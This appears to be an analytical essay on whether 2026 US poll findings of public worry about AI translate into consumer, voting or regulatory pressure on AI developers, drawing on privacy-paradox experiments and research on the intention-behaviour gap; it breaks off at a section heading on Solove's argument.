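# Will stated public concern about AI risk translate into behavior that pressures developers?

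## What people say about AI, and what would count as pressure

In most research, public concern about artificial intelligence (AI) means the worry people report in surveys. Large majorities in the United States say that AI is developing too fast, that they distrust the people who run AI companies, and that they want the government to set rules. Advocates of slower or more careful development often count on these majorities to pressure AI developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable models, or the lawmakers who could regulate them.

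Telling a pollster that AI is worrying does not by itself put pressure on developers. A worried person can keep paying for ChatGPT, vote based on grocery prices and oppose any safety rule that costs money. Social scientists use the term "attitude-behavior gap" for the difference between what people say they value or intend and what they do. Studies of privacy had documented this gap long before pollsters asked about chatbots. How wide it is for AI, and whether enough people act on their concern to affect developers, are empirical questions, and much of the evidence dates only from 2026.

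### The polls of late 2026

AP-NORC, a polling center that the Associated Press runs with NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% think AI is developing too quickly and 8% think it is developing too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Another 27% answered "about right", according to the Associated Press's story on the poll, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

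Quinnipiac University, a Connecticut school with a long-running national poll, asked US adults a darker question the same month: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In response, 38% said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, which together make up the 73% reported in headlines. Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all. The Quinnipiac University Poll published the results in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on September 30, soon after a round of public warnings about rogue AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own).

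*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026, Our World in Data) compares five surveys, since a single poll can easily mislead, and in all five more people were negative about AI than positive. The surveys came from Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos, ran between March and October 2026, and each reached at least 1,320 adults. Roser included only surveys that recruit people at random, because opt-in polls, which anyone can join, can be badly wrong. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew put the same question to a random sample, the figure was 3%. An earlier literature review from the Centre for the Governance of AI, *What does the public think about AI?*, found mixed evidence on which way people leaned.

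Pew has asked the question for longest. It wants to know whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" leaves people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. For June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) lists 52%, 9% and 37%, from 3,488 adults. The concerned share stood at 37% in November 2021, when the wording was slightly different, and at 38% in December 2022. By the summer of 2023 it had reached 52%, and there it has stayed, give or take two points. So on this measure the public's worry jumped once, in the months after ChatGPT appeared, and then sat still through three years of enormous change in the technology. If Americans behaved differently toward AI companies in 2026 than in 2024, a rise in this number is not the reason. (Other measures do move. Gallup (2026) found attitudes improving for two years and then cooling in 2026,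 most of all among young adults.)

### Three worries that go by one name

Headlines about "AI concern" combine general unease about the technology, fear of catastrophe, and more ordinary worries about jobs, children and power bills. Some of these concerns are more common than others, and they would pressure developers to make different changes.

Pew's question and an Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults from October 9 to 13 both measure general unease about AI. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 57% of those Ipsos polled called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. They were less negative about its effect on themselves, with 50% calling it good for them and 49% bad. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) shows the same pattern in February, when 40% expected a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 31%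 expected one on themselves. This difference may matter a good deal, because if people shop with themselves in mind and vote with the country in mind, worry about AI should affect their votes before it affects their subscriptions.

Fear of catastrophe is harder to measure, because the results depend so heavily on how the question is worded. Quinnipiac asked about a future in which AI "could potentially threaten" survival, and someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred can honestly answer "somewhat concerned". In the Ipsos poll, a third of people rated the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI as high. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a poll for the magazine The Argument in which 27% of registered voters thought extinction from AI likely. YouGov, which draws on an opt-in panel, found that 41% were concerned that technology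 of any kind, not just AI, will end the human race.

| Poll | What people judged | Who and when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten" human survival | US adults, September 2026 | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov | Concern that a technology will end the human race | US adults | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| ABC News | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 2,545 US adults, October 2026 | 33% "high risk" |
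| Jain | Likelihood that AI will make humanity extinct | 3,008 registered voters, May–June 2026 | 27% likely |

The table compares different samples from different months, so it isn't a controlled experiment, but the drop from 73% to 27% is far larger than sampling error can explain. A campaign would have two quite different groups to draw on. Roughly a quarter to a third of Americans regard extinction from AI as a serious prospect, and another 40% or so will say the possibility bothers them if a pollster brings it up.

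Even among the 73%, not everyone fears AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% picked humans using AI to do harm and 33% picked autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same month that most Americans do worry that AI models will harm people on their own, which is compatible with Quinnipiac's result because a person can hold both fears and rank one above the other. Fear of extinction also differs by politics. In the Ipsos poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of it, and the parties were also 16 points apart on whether AI is bad for society (63% and 47%). They were closer on Pew's question, where Roser notes that 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans are more concerned than excited. The split over extinction looks recent. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports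 that concern about that outcome rose among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%.

People also worry about effects closer to home. Pew found 71% expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and the March Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found 70% expecting the same. In the Ipsos poll, more people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (73%) or eliminating many jobs (65%) than saw a high risk of extinction. About two-thirds opposed new data centers, the warehouses of computers that AI runs on, and opposition was higher when the question was about their own community. Of the 1,397 adults in Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% opposed a data center where they live, and Texas Scorecard (2026) reports that 72% cited electricity costs as a reason and 64% cited water use. In a YouGov poll, 79% of Americans were concerned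 about technology's effect on children's development, though that question, too, covered more than AI.

Only some of the public's fears about AI bear on whether advanced AI is safe, and a campaign that treats them all alike will misinterpret its successes. If anger about electricity bills forces a developer to build its own power plant, the developer has felt real pressure, but not to test its models more carefully. Worry about jobs might produce a tax or a retraining fund. Fears about local problems and monthly bills are probably easier to act on than fears about safety.

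### Why the percentages run high

Survey results on AI depend partly on whether the question offers a middle option. Pew's does, and 37% chose it, while 9% gave a positive answer and 52% a negative one. The Ipsos question left almost everyone on one side or the other. Its positive share was much higher, at 42%, but its negative share was only slightly higher, at 57%. The questions are not identical, but it looks as if most people who call AI "good" when they have to choose are lukewarm about it, while critics hold their view more firmly.

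Poll results also depend on whether people are asked to weigh concern against excitement. Quinnipiac's March poll asked about the two separately, and 80% were at least somewhat concerned while 35% were at least somewhat excited, so at least 15% must have been both. Pew asks people to weigh one against the other, and 52% are more concerned than excited. Neither figure is wrong, but an organizer who quotes the 80% is counting some people who are also excited about AI.

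Other respondents may have had no view on AI before they were polled. Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at Pew, told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with an interview podcast, that AI is not "very front of mind" for the general public. When Pew offers "not sure" as an answer, the percentage choosing it on some AI questions is in the high teens to low twenties. A poll without that option nudges some of those people into picking a side.

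Most of these questions also leave out competing issues. AP-NORC had people rate how important several goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten rated keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and about as many rated protecting workers that highly. Majorities also gave those ratings to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. Respondents could rate every goal extremely important, whereas a voter gets only one vote for each office. Pollsters who make people rank AI against other issues get far smaller numbers. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll put it among their top two issues.

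Last, the polls don't test what respondents would personally give up for AI safety. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, found that 65% say the government has done too little to regulate AI, but agreeing with that requires no sacrifice. Quinnipiac did name trade-offs in September. It asked about independent safety standards for AI companies "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% were in favor with 9% against. It also set safety against staying at the forefront of innovation, and safety won 81% to 14%, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). Still, no one in these polls had to accept a higher subscription fee or a worse chatbot. Slower development mainly affects companies, or the country in some diffuse way, and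 a respondent who has just said that AI will do more harm than good may not consider it a loss at all.

Support also divides when people are given several options. Quinnipiac offered four on the pace of development, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News likewise found that Americans preferred slower development to a halt. It would be accurate to report that 77% in the Quinnipiac poll want AI slowed or stopped, but that would obscure a disagreement that any bill would have to settle.

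Even so, five well-run surveys with different questions all show that the public leans toward worry about AI. Their results differ on how widespread and how intense that worry is, and predicting action depends on both.

### Attitudes, intentions and choices

Four terms from psychology and economics help distinguish concern from action. An attitude is a judgment that something is good or bad, such as Maria's belief that flying is bad for the climate. An intention is a plan to act, such as her plan to take the train to her sister's wedding in June. Behavior is what a person does, and Maria ends up flying. Salience is how much an issue matters to someone compared with other issues, and in June the climate matters less to Maria than avoiding nine hours on a train with two small children.

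Economists describe the same trip in terms of preferences. A stated preference is what people say they would choose, as when Maria told a travel survey that she would pay $40 extra to go by rail. A revealed preference is what people show by their choices, as when Maria saw both fares on the screen and bought the flight. Economists tend to trust the purchase over the survey because the purchase cost her money. But a purchase is good evidence of a preference only if the buyer had an alternative. If no train had run that weekend, her plane ticket would reveal very little about what she prefers.

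Nearly all the results in the polls above measure attitudes. The closest to intention is Quinnipiac's September finding that 71% prefer candidates who support stricter AI guardrails (Quinnipiac University Poll, *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House*, 2026), but even that is a stated preference about an unnamed candidate with no other positions. AP-NORC reported that 21% of adults "have used or plan to use" AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, which combines behavior and intention in one number.

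### From worry to pressure

In AI governance, pressure is public behavior that makes it harder for a developer or lawmaker to carry on as before. Several things have to happen before a worried answer to a phone poll has that effect. The person has to actually be concerned and give that concern some priority over the other things in her life. She then has to decide to act on it, and follow through. Enough other people have to do the same, and the developer or lawmaker has to respond.

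People drop out at every step from concern to action, and the losses compound. Suppose 73% of adults are concerned, one in ten of those gives AI real priority, half of that group means to act, and a third of those follow through. The fractions after the 73% are invented but not outlandish, and they leave about 1.2% of American adults, or some three million people. How much pressure they put on developers depends on what they do and how concentrated they are. Three million paying customers cancelling in the same week would alarm any AI company, but three million voters scattered over districts that one party always wins might change nothing.

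Two of the people whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed show how concern can fail to turn into pressure on developers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, expects self-driving trucks to take jobs like his, but says, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, fears for children and wants AI regulated, but she doubts that Democrats would handle it any better than Republicans. In the poll, 39% of adults likewise trust neither party on AI. Stewart also regularly uses AI to write assignments, though a teacher can find a tool useful for lesson planning and still want limits on what companies offer to teenagers.

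Real cases also skip steps. Someone may cancel a subscription on a whim because switching to a free rival is easy, even though AI is not one of her priorities. A legislator may see a poll, fear losing the next election and change a vote before any voter has acted. Some responses would have happened without public pressure. Ortutay and Sanders point out that leaders of frontier AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. If one of those companies slowed down after a protest, the protest would not necessarily be the cause.

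People can put pressure on developers in three ways. They can subscribe to products, cancel or switch, which affects developers' revenue. They can vote for candidates or on ballot measures, which affects developers indirectly, through the people who write the rules. They can also keep supporting regulation once it costs them money or makes things less convenient, and perhaps sign petitions or donate to support it. Lawmakers need that kind of support for a rule to survive the first complaints about these burdens.

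People disagree about how much public concern turns into pressure through these channels. Some think stated concern predicts little behavior, and they cite the privacy paradox, the finding that people who say they value privacy often give up personal data for little in return. Others attribute the gap between concern and behavior largely to vague survey questions and a lack of alternatives, and say it narrows when researchers ask about a specific act and people have a real choice. A third group expects pressure from organized minorities rather than from average opinion, because these minorities care enough about one issue to act on it whatever the majority does.

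## The view that stated concern predicts little behavior

Privacy researchers have spent about 25 years comparing how much people say they care about their personal data with what they do with it. Acquisti and Grossklags (2003) noted that products for protecting personal information had sold poorly. In the review *Privacy attitudes and privacy behaviour*, Kokolakis (2015) traces the idea of a privacy paradox to interviews with online shoppers in 2001. The shoppers feared that retailers were collecting too much about them but kept buying online and using their loyalty cards.

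The case for expecting little from public worry about AI rests largely on this research, which could support either of two claims. The modest claim is that people do less than their answers suggest, so raising concern can still help a campaign, but by less than the polls imply. The bolder claim is that worried people behave much like everyone else, so raising concern doesn't help. The experiments support the modest claim well but the bolder one only in some cases.

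### What people gave away

Spiekermann, Grossklags and Berendt (2001), in *E-privacy in 2nd Generation E-Commerce*, had 206 volunteers, 95% of them students, shop for a compact camera or a winter jacket in a computer lab at Humboldt University in Berlin. The volunteers shopped with their own money, and a lottery gave one in ten the right to buy at 60% off. An animated shopping assistant called Luci offered product recommendations and could display 56 multiple-choice questions, each with a "no answer" button. Some questions were about zoom lenses, and others were about how photogenic or conceited the shoppers thought they were. A separate group of 39 people had judged about a third of the questions not really legitimate for a shop to ask.

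Before shopping, everyone filled in a privacy questionnaire and signed one of two privacy statements. The version for 88 people cited their rights under European data protection law and said that a reputable company would receive the data. The other 118 people read that the data would go to an anonymous entity and that the researchers did not know what it would do with them.

The 171 people in the final analysis answered 86% of Luci's questions on average, and only three avoided the dialogue. The version of the privacy statement did not significantly affect how much they revealed. The researchers also grouped people by their questionnaire answers. The 50 most worried, whom they called privacy fundamentalists, also answered 86% of Luci's questions, only 10 percentage points fewer than the least worried group.

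Another result from the same experiment is less often useful to pessimists. Before the questions began, Luci's introductory page had a space for a home address, with no reason given for filling it in. Across both privacy statements, 13 of the 50 fundamentalists (26%) left their address, compared with 27 of the 42 least worried shoppers (64%). Worry predicted behavior rather well when the request was blunt and pointless, and hardly at all once the requests came as part of a helpful conversation. (The logs record whether people answered, which is not the same as whether they told the truth.)

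Spiekermann and colleagues compared general attitudes with particular acts, so a skeptic could say that participants had never said they would withhold the specific information they gave away. Norberg, Horne and Horne addressed this objection in 2007 by asking about the same things twice. They first asked students how willing they would be to disclose 17 specific pieces of personal information. Several weeks later a market researcher asked the students for the same kind of information, and they disclosed significantly more than they had said they would. Kokolakis reports that in a second study with the same two phases, students who saw more risk said they would disclose less, but the researchers found no support for their idea that trust drives what people actually disclose. The gap was much the same whether the request came from a bank or a drug company. This experiment did the most to establish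 the term "privacy paradox", and it showed a gap between intention and behavior, which is harder to explain away than one between a vague worry and an act.

The closest thing in this literature to a consumer boycott is an experiment with DVDs. In *Unwillingness to pay for privacy*, Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch (2010) let 225 students at the Technical University of Berlin buy one film from either of two online branches of the same retailer. The order forms appeared side by side, listed the same films, and required a name, postal address and email address. "Frankfurt" also required the buyer's date of birth and monthly income, while "Cologne" instead required a year of birth and favorite color. Some students saw equal prices, and for others Frankfurt was one euro cheaper.

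In one study, 74 students bought a film from one of two stores, Frankfurt or Cologne. When Frankfurt was cheaper, 39 of 42 buyers chose it. When prices were equal, 15 chose Frankfurt and 17 chose Cologne, which surprised the researchers because Cologne offered more privacy at no extra cost. Only one student withheld their income, and everyone else entered a plausible figure. Yet 95% of the participants said afterwards that they were interested in protecting their personal information, and all 13 equal-price Frankfurt customers who rated the store's privacy practices were dissatisfied with them.

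The even split at equal prices includes buyers who didn't mind the question about income. In that group, 25 of the 32 buyers said they were less willing to reveal their income than their favorite color, and 17 of those 25 (68%) had bought from Cologne. None of the other seven had. At equal prices, then, what people said matched what they did fairly closely. In the group with the discount, 35 buyers had the same preference, but only three of them (9%) bought from Cologne. The numbers are small, and the students answered after buying, so some may have fitted their answers to their purchase. Still, most of the people who took the discount later said they disliked giving out their income. Their preference for privacy seems to have been real but worth less than a euro to them.

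The last of the four field experiments, reported in *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2017), took place during the rollout of a digital wallet to thousands of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers asked students for their friends' email addresses and offered some students free pizza in return, which sharply reduced the share who protected their friends' privacy. They also shuffled the order in which students saw the available wallets, which differed in how well they guarded against surveillance. The order affected which wallet students adopted, often against their stated preferences. Giving students more information about the trade-offs did not help.

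MIT students presumably understand digital technology better than most people, so ignorance is not the obvious explanation. Susan Athey's summary, in the World Economic Forum's *Would you give up your friend's privacy for pizza?* (2017), was that people seem unwilling to take "expensive actions or even very small actions" to protect their privacy.

Nearly everyone in these experiments was a student, but the link between worry and behavior is also weak in larger pools of people. Dienlin, Masur and Trepte cite two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, in *A longitudinal analysis of the privacy paradox*. The correlation between concern about online privacy and sharing personal information was −0.13 in one and −0.06 in the other, where −1 would mean that the most worried always share the least and 0 that there is no link. If a correlation of −0.13 held across the population,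 about 46% of the more worried half would share more than the typical person, compared with about 54% of the less worried half. Dienlin and colleagues count even a small link as evidence against the privacy paradox, which holds that concern and sharing are unrelated. But an organizer trying to pressure a company would find a difference of eight percentage points small.

### Why sincere worry may not lead to action

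People can sincerely state a concern and still not act on it. One explanation is that they value present benefits more than future risks. Alessandro Acquisti, an economist who studies privacy, built a model in 2004 around this tendency, which Kokolakis calls the immediate gratification bias.

Present bias can turn an honest answer into a false prediction. In a made-up example, Daniel thinks a certain discount is worth $1, and that avoiding the risk of his data leaking a year later is worth $1.50. Like many people, he counts anything that isn't immediate at half its value. If a survey asks him today about a purchase next month, he halves both amounts because both the discount and the leak are in the future. The discount counts for 50 cents and the leak for 75, so he says he would keep his data to himself. At the checkout next month, the discount is immediate and counts for the full dollar,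 while the leak still counts for 75 cents, so he takes the discount. Daniel answered the survey honestly, and he would give the same answer again if asked about the following month.

Timing can't explain all of the results. When prices were equal, the Frankfurt shop offered no reward for disclosure, yet eight students who minded disclosing their income disclosed it there anyway. This may be partly because people take whichever option is in front of them. The order of the wallets at MIT had this effect, and so do the cookie banners that ask website visitors to accept tracking. *Designing Consent* reports a field experiment that randomized such banners. Placing an option behind extra clicks strongly shifted people toward whatever was easier to reach, and many dismissed the banner without choosing. A preference that a couple of clicks can outweigh can't be very strong, but the same friction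 would help a campaign if protecting oneself were the easy option.

People give up nothing by answering privacy surveys or AI polls, and a person may call privacy very important partly because it seems the respectable thing to say. When acting on that opinion costs one euro, some people who expressed it will choose not to pay.

Acquisti also suggested that the people who understand privacy risks best may do little about them. They may realize that complete protection is unrealistic and doubt that a strict strategy will ever benefit them. In that case, their inaction reflects hopelessness as much as indifference. Other researchers doubt that there is a paradox to explain. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026), for example, attributes seemingly careless choices to uncertainty about risk.

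### How much of an intention survives

Privacy might be a peculiar case, so it helps to know how well intentions predict behavior in general. Psychologists have mostly studied this by correlation, which can't establish whether intentions cause behavior. In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, Webb and Sheeran (2006) found 47 experiments that had randomly assigned people to a treatment, strengthened their intentions, and then measured their behavior.

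On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behavior by 0.36, a little over half as much. The average person in the treated groups ranked above about 75% of the people in the comparison groups in strength of intention, but above only about 64% in behavior.

That ratio varies across the meta-analyses that Conner and Norman (2025) review in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, which include Webb and Sheeran's and later ones. In 11 experiments on exercise, intentions rose by 0.45 but physical activity rose by only 0.15. In 25 experiments on exercise and healthy eating, intentions rose by 0.64 and behavior by 0.41. Webb and Sheeran also examined 15 studies in which the treatment had failed to change intentions, and behavior still shifted by 0.20, so some of the behavior change that seems to come from intentions probably has other causes.

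Most of the gap between intention and behavior comes from people who intend to act and then don't, whom Sheeran and Webb (2016) call "inclined abstainers" in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*. People who act without having intended to account for much less of it. Some inclined abstainers forget. In one laboratory study, 8% of young, healthy participants forgot to do what they had intended after a five-second delay, and 24% forgot when something divided their attention. Others miss their chance, find the task harder than they expected, give in to a competing goal or carry on out of habit.

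These experiments count against the bolder claim that concern predicts nothing, because changing what people intend does change what they do. But the benchmark is generous when applied to AI, for two reasons. First, it starts with intentions to perform a particular act, whereas nearly every AI poll measures a general attitude. Conner and Norman put the average correlation with later behavior at 0.42 for intentions and 0.30 for attitudes. These attitudes concern specific acts, such as exercising regularly, and the figure for them falls to 0.14 when researchers take past behavior into account. Second, much of the research concerns health, where the person who makes the effort gets the benefit.

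Conner and Norman also report that treatments that changed people's attitudes had larger effects when the aim was to do more of something, such as exercise, than when it was to do less of something, such as snacking. A boycott campaign that asks people to use a chatbot less is seeking the harder kind of change. People who use it every day would also have to break a habit, and Sheeran and Webb list habit among the things that weaken the effect of intentions. Signing a petition or writing to a legislator at least involves doing something new rather than cutting back.

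### Chatbots and AI apps

Two studies extend the privacy research to AI, though neither is as strong as the experiments with shoppers. In *Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users*, Ive, Yadav and colleagues (2024) had 41 people chat with a simple bot about a pet, a graduation ceremony or a morning routine. These chats could draw out personal details, such as a pet's name, which many people use as a password or security answer. Participants also answered questions on an online form and took a short privacy survey. By the researchers' coding, 27% did not understand how chatbot providers handle data and 76% did not grasp basic privacy risks. Users with more expertise were, if anything, less careful about what they disclosed.

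This last result resembles the one from MIT, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers had promised to store participants' conversations locally, anonymize them and not share them with any outside AI company. Someone who understands privacy and believes that promise has good reason to relax. The sample was also small, mostly from a university, and recruited through convenience and word of mouth. At most, the study shows that knowing about privacy risks does not make people guarded by default. Ive and colleagues do give a reason to expect a strong paradox with commercial chatbots. Because these chatbots are useful, easy to talk to and humanlike, people put the short-term benefit ahead of the long-term risk. Luci had the same advantages in 2000, although it offered users far less.

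Willems, Schmid and colleagues (2023), in *AI-driven public services and the privacy paradox*, had a much better sample of 1,048 citizens, chosen to be representative. In their vignette experiment, each person read a short description of an imaginary situation, whose details the researchers varied, and said whether they would download a mobile app to use a public service that runs on AI. Despite general concerns about privacy, neither the amount of personal information the app required nor a more humanlike interface made a difference to their answers.

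Willems and colleagues take this as confirmation of the privacy paradox, but their study measured stated willingness to download an app, not actual downloads, so the mismatch is between two survey answers. Refusing a hypothetical app took no effort or sacrifice, yet people didn't refuse the more intrusive versions more often. Their general worry didn't carry over to a concrete choice, even on paper.

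Both studies are still about personal data, so neither would show whether someone who readily shares personal details with a chatbot is alarmed about what later AI systems might do to her job or to humanity. For worry about AI itself, the closest counterpart to the privacy experiments is a petition experiment in three countries, in which people were asked to act.

### From privacy to AI

The argument is an analogy with privacy. People said they valued privacy but gave it up for small rewards, because the rewards were immediate, the harm was distant, and protecting themselves took effort. AI presents the same trade-off on a larger scale. A chatbot is useful now, while the harm people fear is years away and would fall on everyone, and one person who abstains changes nothing. On this view, people will keep using the product while telling pollsters they are worried. How convincing the argument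 is depends on how well each premise applies to AI.

The premise about immediate benefit looks stronger for AI, at least for regular users. In Berlin that benefit was one euro, whereas someone who uses a chatbot for work gets far more than that every day they use it. Stephanie Stewart, the teacher in the AP-NORC poll who wants AI regulated and writes assignments with it, would lose the time it saves her if she stopped using AI altogether. She would lose much less by switching to another developer whose product is about as good. The better comparison for switching is with the two DVD shops at equal prices, where about two-thirds of the students who minded the question about income avoided it. The analogy therefore gives strong grounds for doubting that worried people will quit AI, but rather weak grounds for doubting that they would switch developers.

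Whether the harm is distant depends on which harm people have in mind. Extinction is more remote than anything in the privacy experiments, since people know others whose data have leaked and nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe. If the immediate gratification bias can outweigh the fear of a leaked income, it should easily outweigh the fear of a danger that many people place decades away. But if people are thinking of electricity bills, or a job that a company is cutting this year, the premise that harm is distant is weaker for AI than for privacy. People can feel those harms now, and the electricity bill comes every month even if they never use a chatbot.

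The largest difference is in what one person's restraint achieves. A shopper who buys from Cologne keeps her income private whatever other shoppers do. But a person who cancels a chatbot subscription because she fears a catastrophe is exactly as exposed to it as her neighbor who didn't cancel. Economists call this a free-rider problem. Suppose, for illustration, that she values her own life at $10 million and that her cancellation lowers the chance of a fatal catastrophe by one in a trillion. That reduction is worth a thousandth of a cent to her, far less than even a mediocre chatbot. A purely self-interested person would keep the subscription however worried she was, so we couldn't infer the strength of her fear from her behavior.

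The same calculation gives a much larger figure if she cares about other people. Eight billion lives at $10 million each, multiplied by one in a trillion, come to $80,000. Few people do this calculation, and the one in a trillion is a guess that could be far too high. But it shows that the premise "one person's abstention changes nothing" leads to inaction only if people act mainly for themselves, and they often don't. Millions of people vote, for example, even though a single vote almost never decides an election. According to Sheeran and Webb, people are also more likely to carry out an intention when they feel morally obliged to or expect to regret it if they don't. The pizza experiment points the other way, since students gave up their friends' privacy for a snack, and friends should be easier to care about than eight billion strangers. On balance, this premise seems stronger for AI than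 for privacy, except among people who see AI risk as a moral issue.

The argument also assumes that privacy choices are like cancelling a subscription, but the two are less alike than they first seem. A person may face dozens of privacy choices in a week, each too trivial to think about, and the easiest answer is usually yes. Cancelling a subscription is a single decision that she can make deliberately, perhaps on the day a news story has angered her. It still takes some effort, though, while staying subscribed takes none, which favors the developer.

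Voting is very different from the privacy experiments. A voter who supports a candidate because of AI doesn't lose access to her chatbot. She may give up her preferred position on taxes or immigration, and we can't learn from a study of shoppers how she would make that trade. We also can't learn from it whether people will accept a law that raises prices or slows products down, because a law binds everyone at once. A person may sensibly refuse to make a sacrifice alone but vote to make it together with everyone else, in which case her purchases would be poor evidence of the rules she wants.

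Companies have an interest in treating consumer behavior as good evidence of how much people care, even if it isn't. Kokolakis points out that proof of a privacy paradox would encourage businesses to collect more data and weaken the case of governments that justify regulation by citing public concern. An AI developer could make the same argument by comparing its subscriber numbers with polls showing concern about AI. But lawmakers sometimes protect privacy before consumers act on their concerns. The milder privacy statement that shoppers signed in Berlin in 2000 listed their rights under a 1995 European directive, which was already in force when they answered Luci's personal questions.

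## The view that the gap comes from poor measures and missing choices

Other researchers see no paradox in the same shoppers' behavior. Some argue that the surveys asked how people felt about privacy in general, and that the answers were wrongly treated as predictions of how those people would fill in every later form. Others argue that people can't act on a concern if they don't know what a company will do with their data or have no alternative. If these researchers are right, the experiments in Berlin and at MIT are a poor guide to AI, and worried people might do much more once they have a clear and easy way to act.

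### Matching the question to the act

Researchers found gaps between stated attitudes and behavior long before online shopping. Armitage and Christian (2003), in *From Attitudes to Behaviour*, describe a study that the sociologist Richard LaPiere published in 1934. He toured the United States with a young Chinese couple at a time of strong anti-Chinese feeling, and only one of the 250 establishments they visited refused to serve them. When he wrote to the same places afterwards, 128 replied, and 118 of those said they would not accept Chinese guests. In 1969, Allan Wicker's review of 42 studies found an average correlation of only 0.15 between attitudes and behavior.

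But LaPiere asked in his letter about Chinese guests in general, whereas the person at the front desk was looking at two particular travelers. Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, turned this kind of mismatch into a rule that psychologists now call the compatibility principle. An attitude predicts an act well only if the question about the attitude matches the act on four elements: what the person does (the action), what she does it to (the target), the circumstances (the context) and when she does it (the time). In the research up to 1977, they found strong links between attitudes and acts only where at least the action and the target matched.

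The usual illustration is the birth control pill. Davidson and Jaccard (1979), in *Variables that moderate the attitude-behavior relation*, followed 244 married women in a midwestern urban area for two years. The women's general attitudes to contraception correlated with their use of the pill at only 0.08, while a more specific measure of attitude correlated at 0.57. The rough conversion that turns privacy's −0.13 into a split of 54% to 46% turns 0.57 into about 69% to 31%. A woman can approve of contraception and not use the pill without being inconsistent, because she may be trying to have a baby or her husband may have had a vasectomy.

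Existing behavior can make specific questions look more predictive than they are. A woman who was already taking the pill at the first interview presumably thought well of taking it, so part of that 0.57 correlation may reflect habits that shaped attitudes, rather than the reverse. Still, Armitage and Christian cite a meta-analysis of eight studies that deliberately varied how closely the question matched the act, and it also found that specific attitudes predicted specific acts significantly better than general attitudes did.

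Davidson and Jaccard found that even a well-matched attitude predicted behavior less well after two years than after one. The link was also weaker when the outcome depended on events outside the woman's control, as having a child often does.

### What "worried about AI" could predict

The four elements show how poorly the AI poll questions match the behavior that would worry a developer. The table compares two poll questions with one possible act, cancelling a ChatGPT subscription over safety concerns.

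| Element | Pew's question about AI in daily life | Quinnipiac's question about candidates | Cancelling ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | None | Preferring a candidate | Ending a subscription |
| Target | AI of every kind | Any candidate who supports stricter guardrails | One product from OpenAI |
| Context | Daily life | No opponent and no other issues | A working week, with rival chatbots a few clicks away |
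| Time | None | None | This month |

Pew's question and the cancellations have only the subject of AI in common. By the compatibility principle, the question should predict cancellations about as poorly as approval of contraception predicted pill use. A retired nurse who has never used a chatbot can be among the 52% who are more concerned than excited, but she has no subscription to cancel. A subscriber who worries mainly about fake videos may see no connection between them and the program that checks his spreadsheets. Quinnipiac's question is a closer match because it at least names something a voter might do.

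A much better poll question would ask subscribers whether they think it would be a good idea to cancel by the end of the month if a developer released a model without adequate testing. The answers would surely predict cancellations better than Pew's do, but almost as surely, well under 52% would say yes. Better questions narrow the gap between stated concern and behavior mostly by lowering the share of people who say yes. They don't increase the number who act, so the measurement argument is of limited use to a campaign.

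General worry might still predict a broad pattern of behavior. In *Increasing Attitude-Behavior Correspondence by Broadening the Scope of the Behavioral Measure*, researchers measured the environmental attitudes of 44 residents of a medium-sized town, then gave them opportunities over eight months to take various actions to help the environment. Attitudes predicted single actions only modestly, with an average correlation of 0.29. They expected attitudes to better predict an index that combined all the actions, because a general attitude should show up across many kinds of behavior.

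The same could be true of AI. A worried person might turn off the assistant on her phone, complain to the school board about chatbots, attend a hearing on a data center and vote for a candidate who talks about AI, without doing any one of these reliably. Taken together, her actions would look quite different from an unworried neighbor's. But each would put pressure on a different target, and OpenAI might face none of it. Pressure on developers usually depends on single acts, which general attitudes predict worst.

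Polls about worry may measure the wrong attitude. *Beyond Privacy Concerns* (Brown, 2023), a doctoral dissertation at Virginia Tech, proposes measuring people's interest in privacy, which includes whether they find it meaningful and feel competent to protect it. Interest was a better predictor than concern of public complaints to companies and outside organizations, and of requests to delete data, but concern better predicted giving a false identity. If AI works the same way, organizers might learn more by asking people whether they feel able to influence AI companies than by asking again how frightened they are.

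### Solove's argument about value and risk

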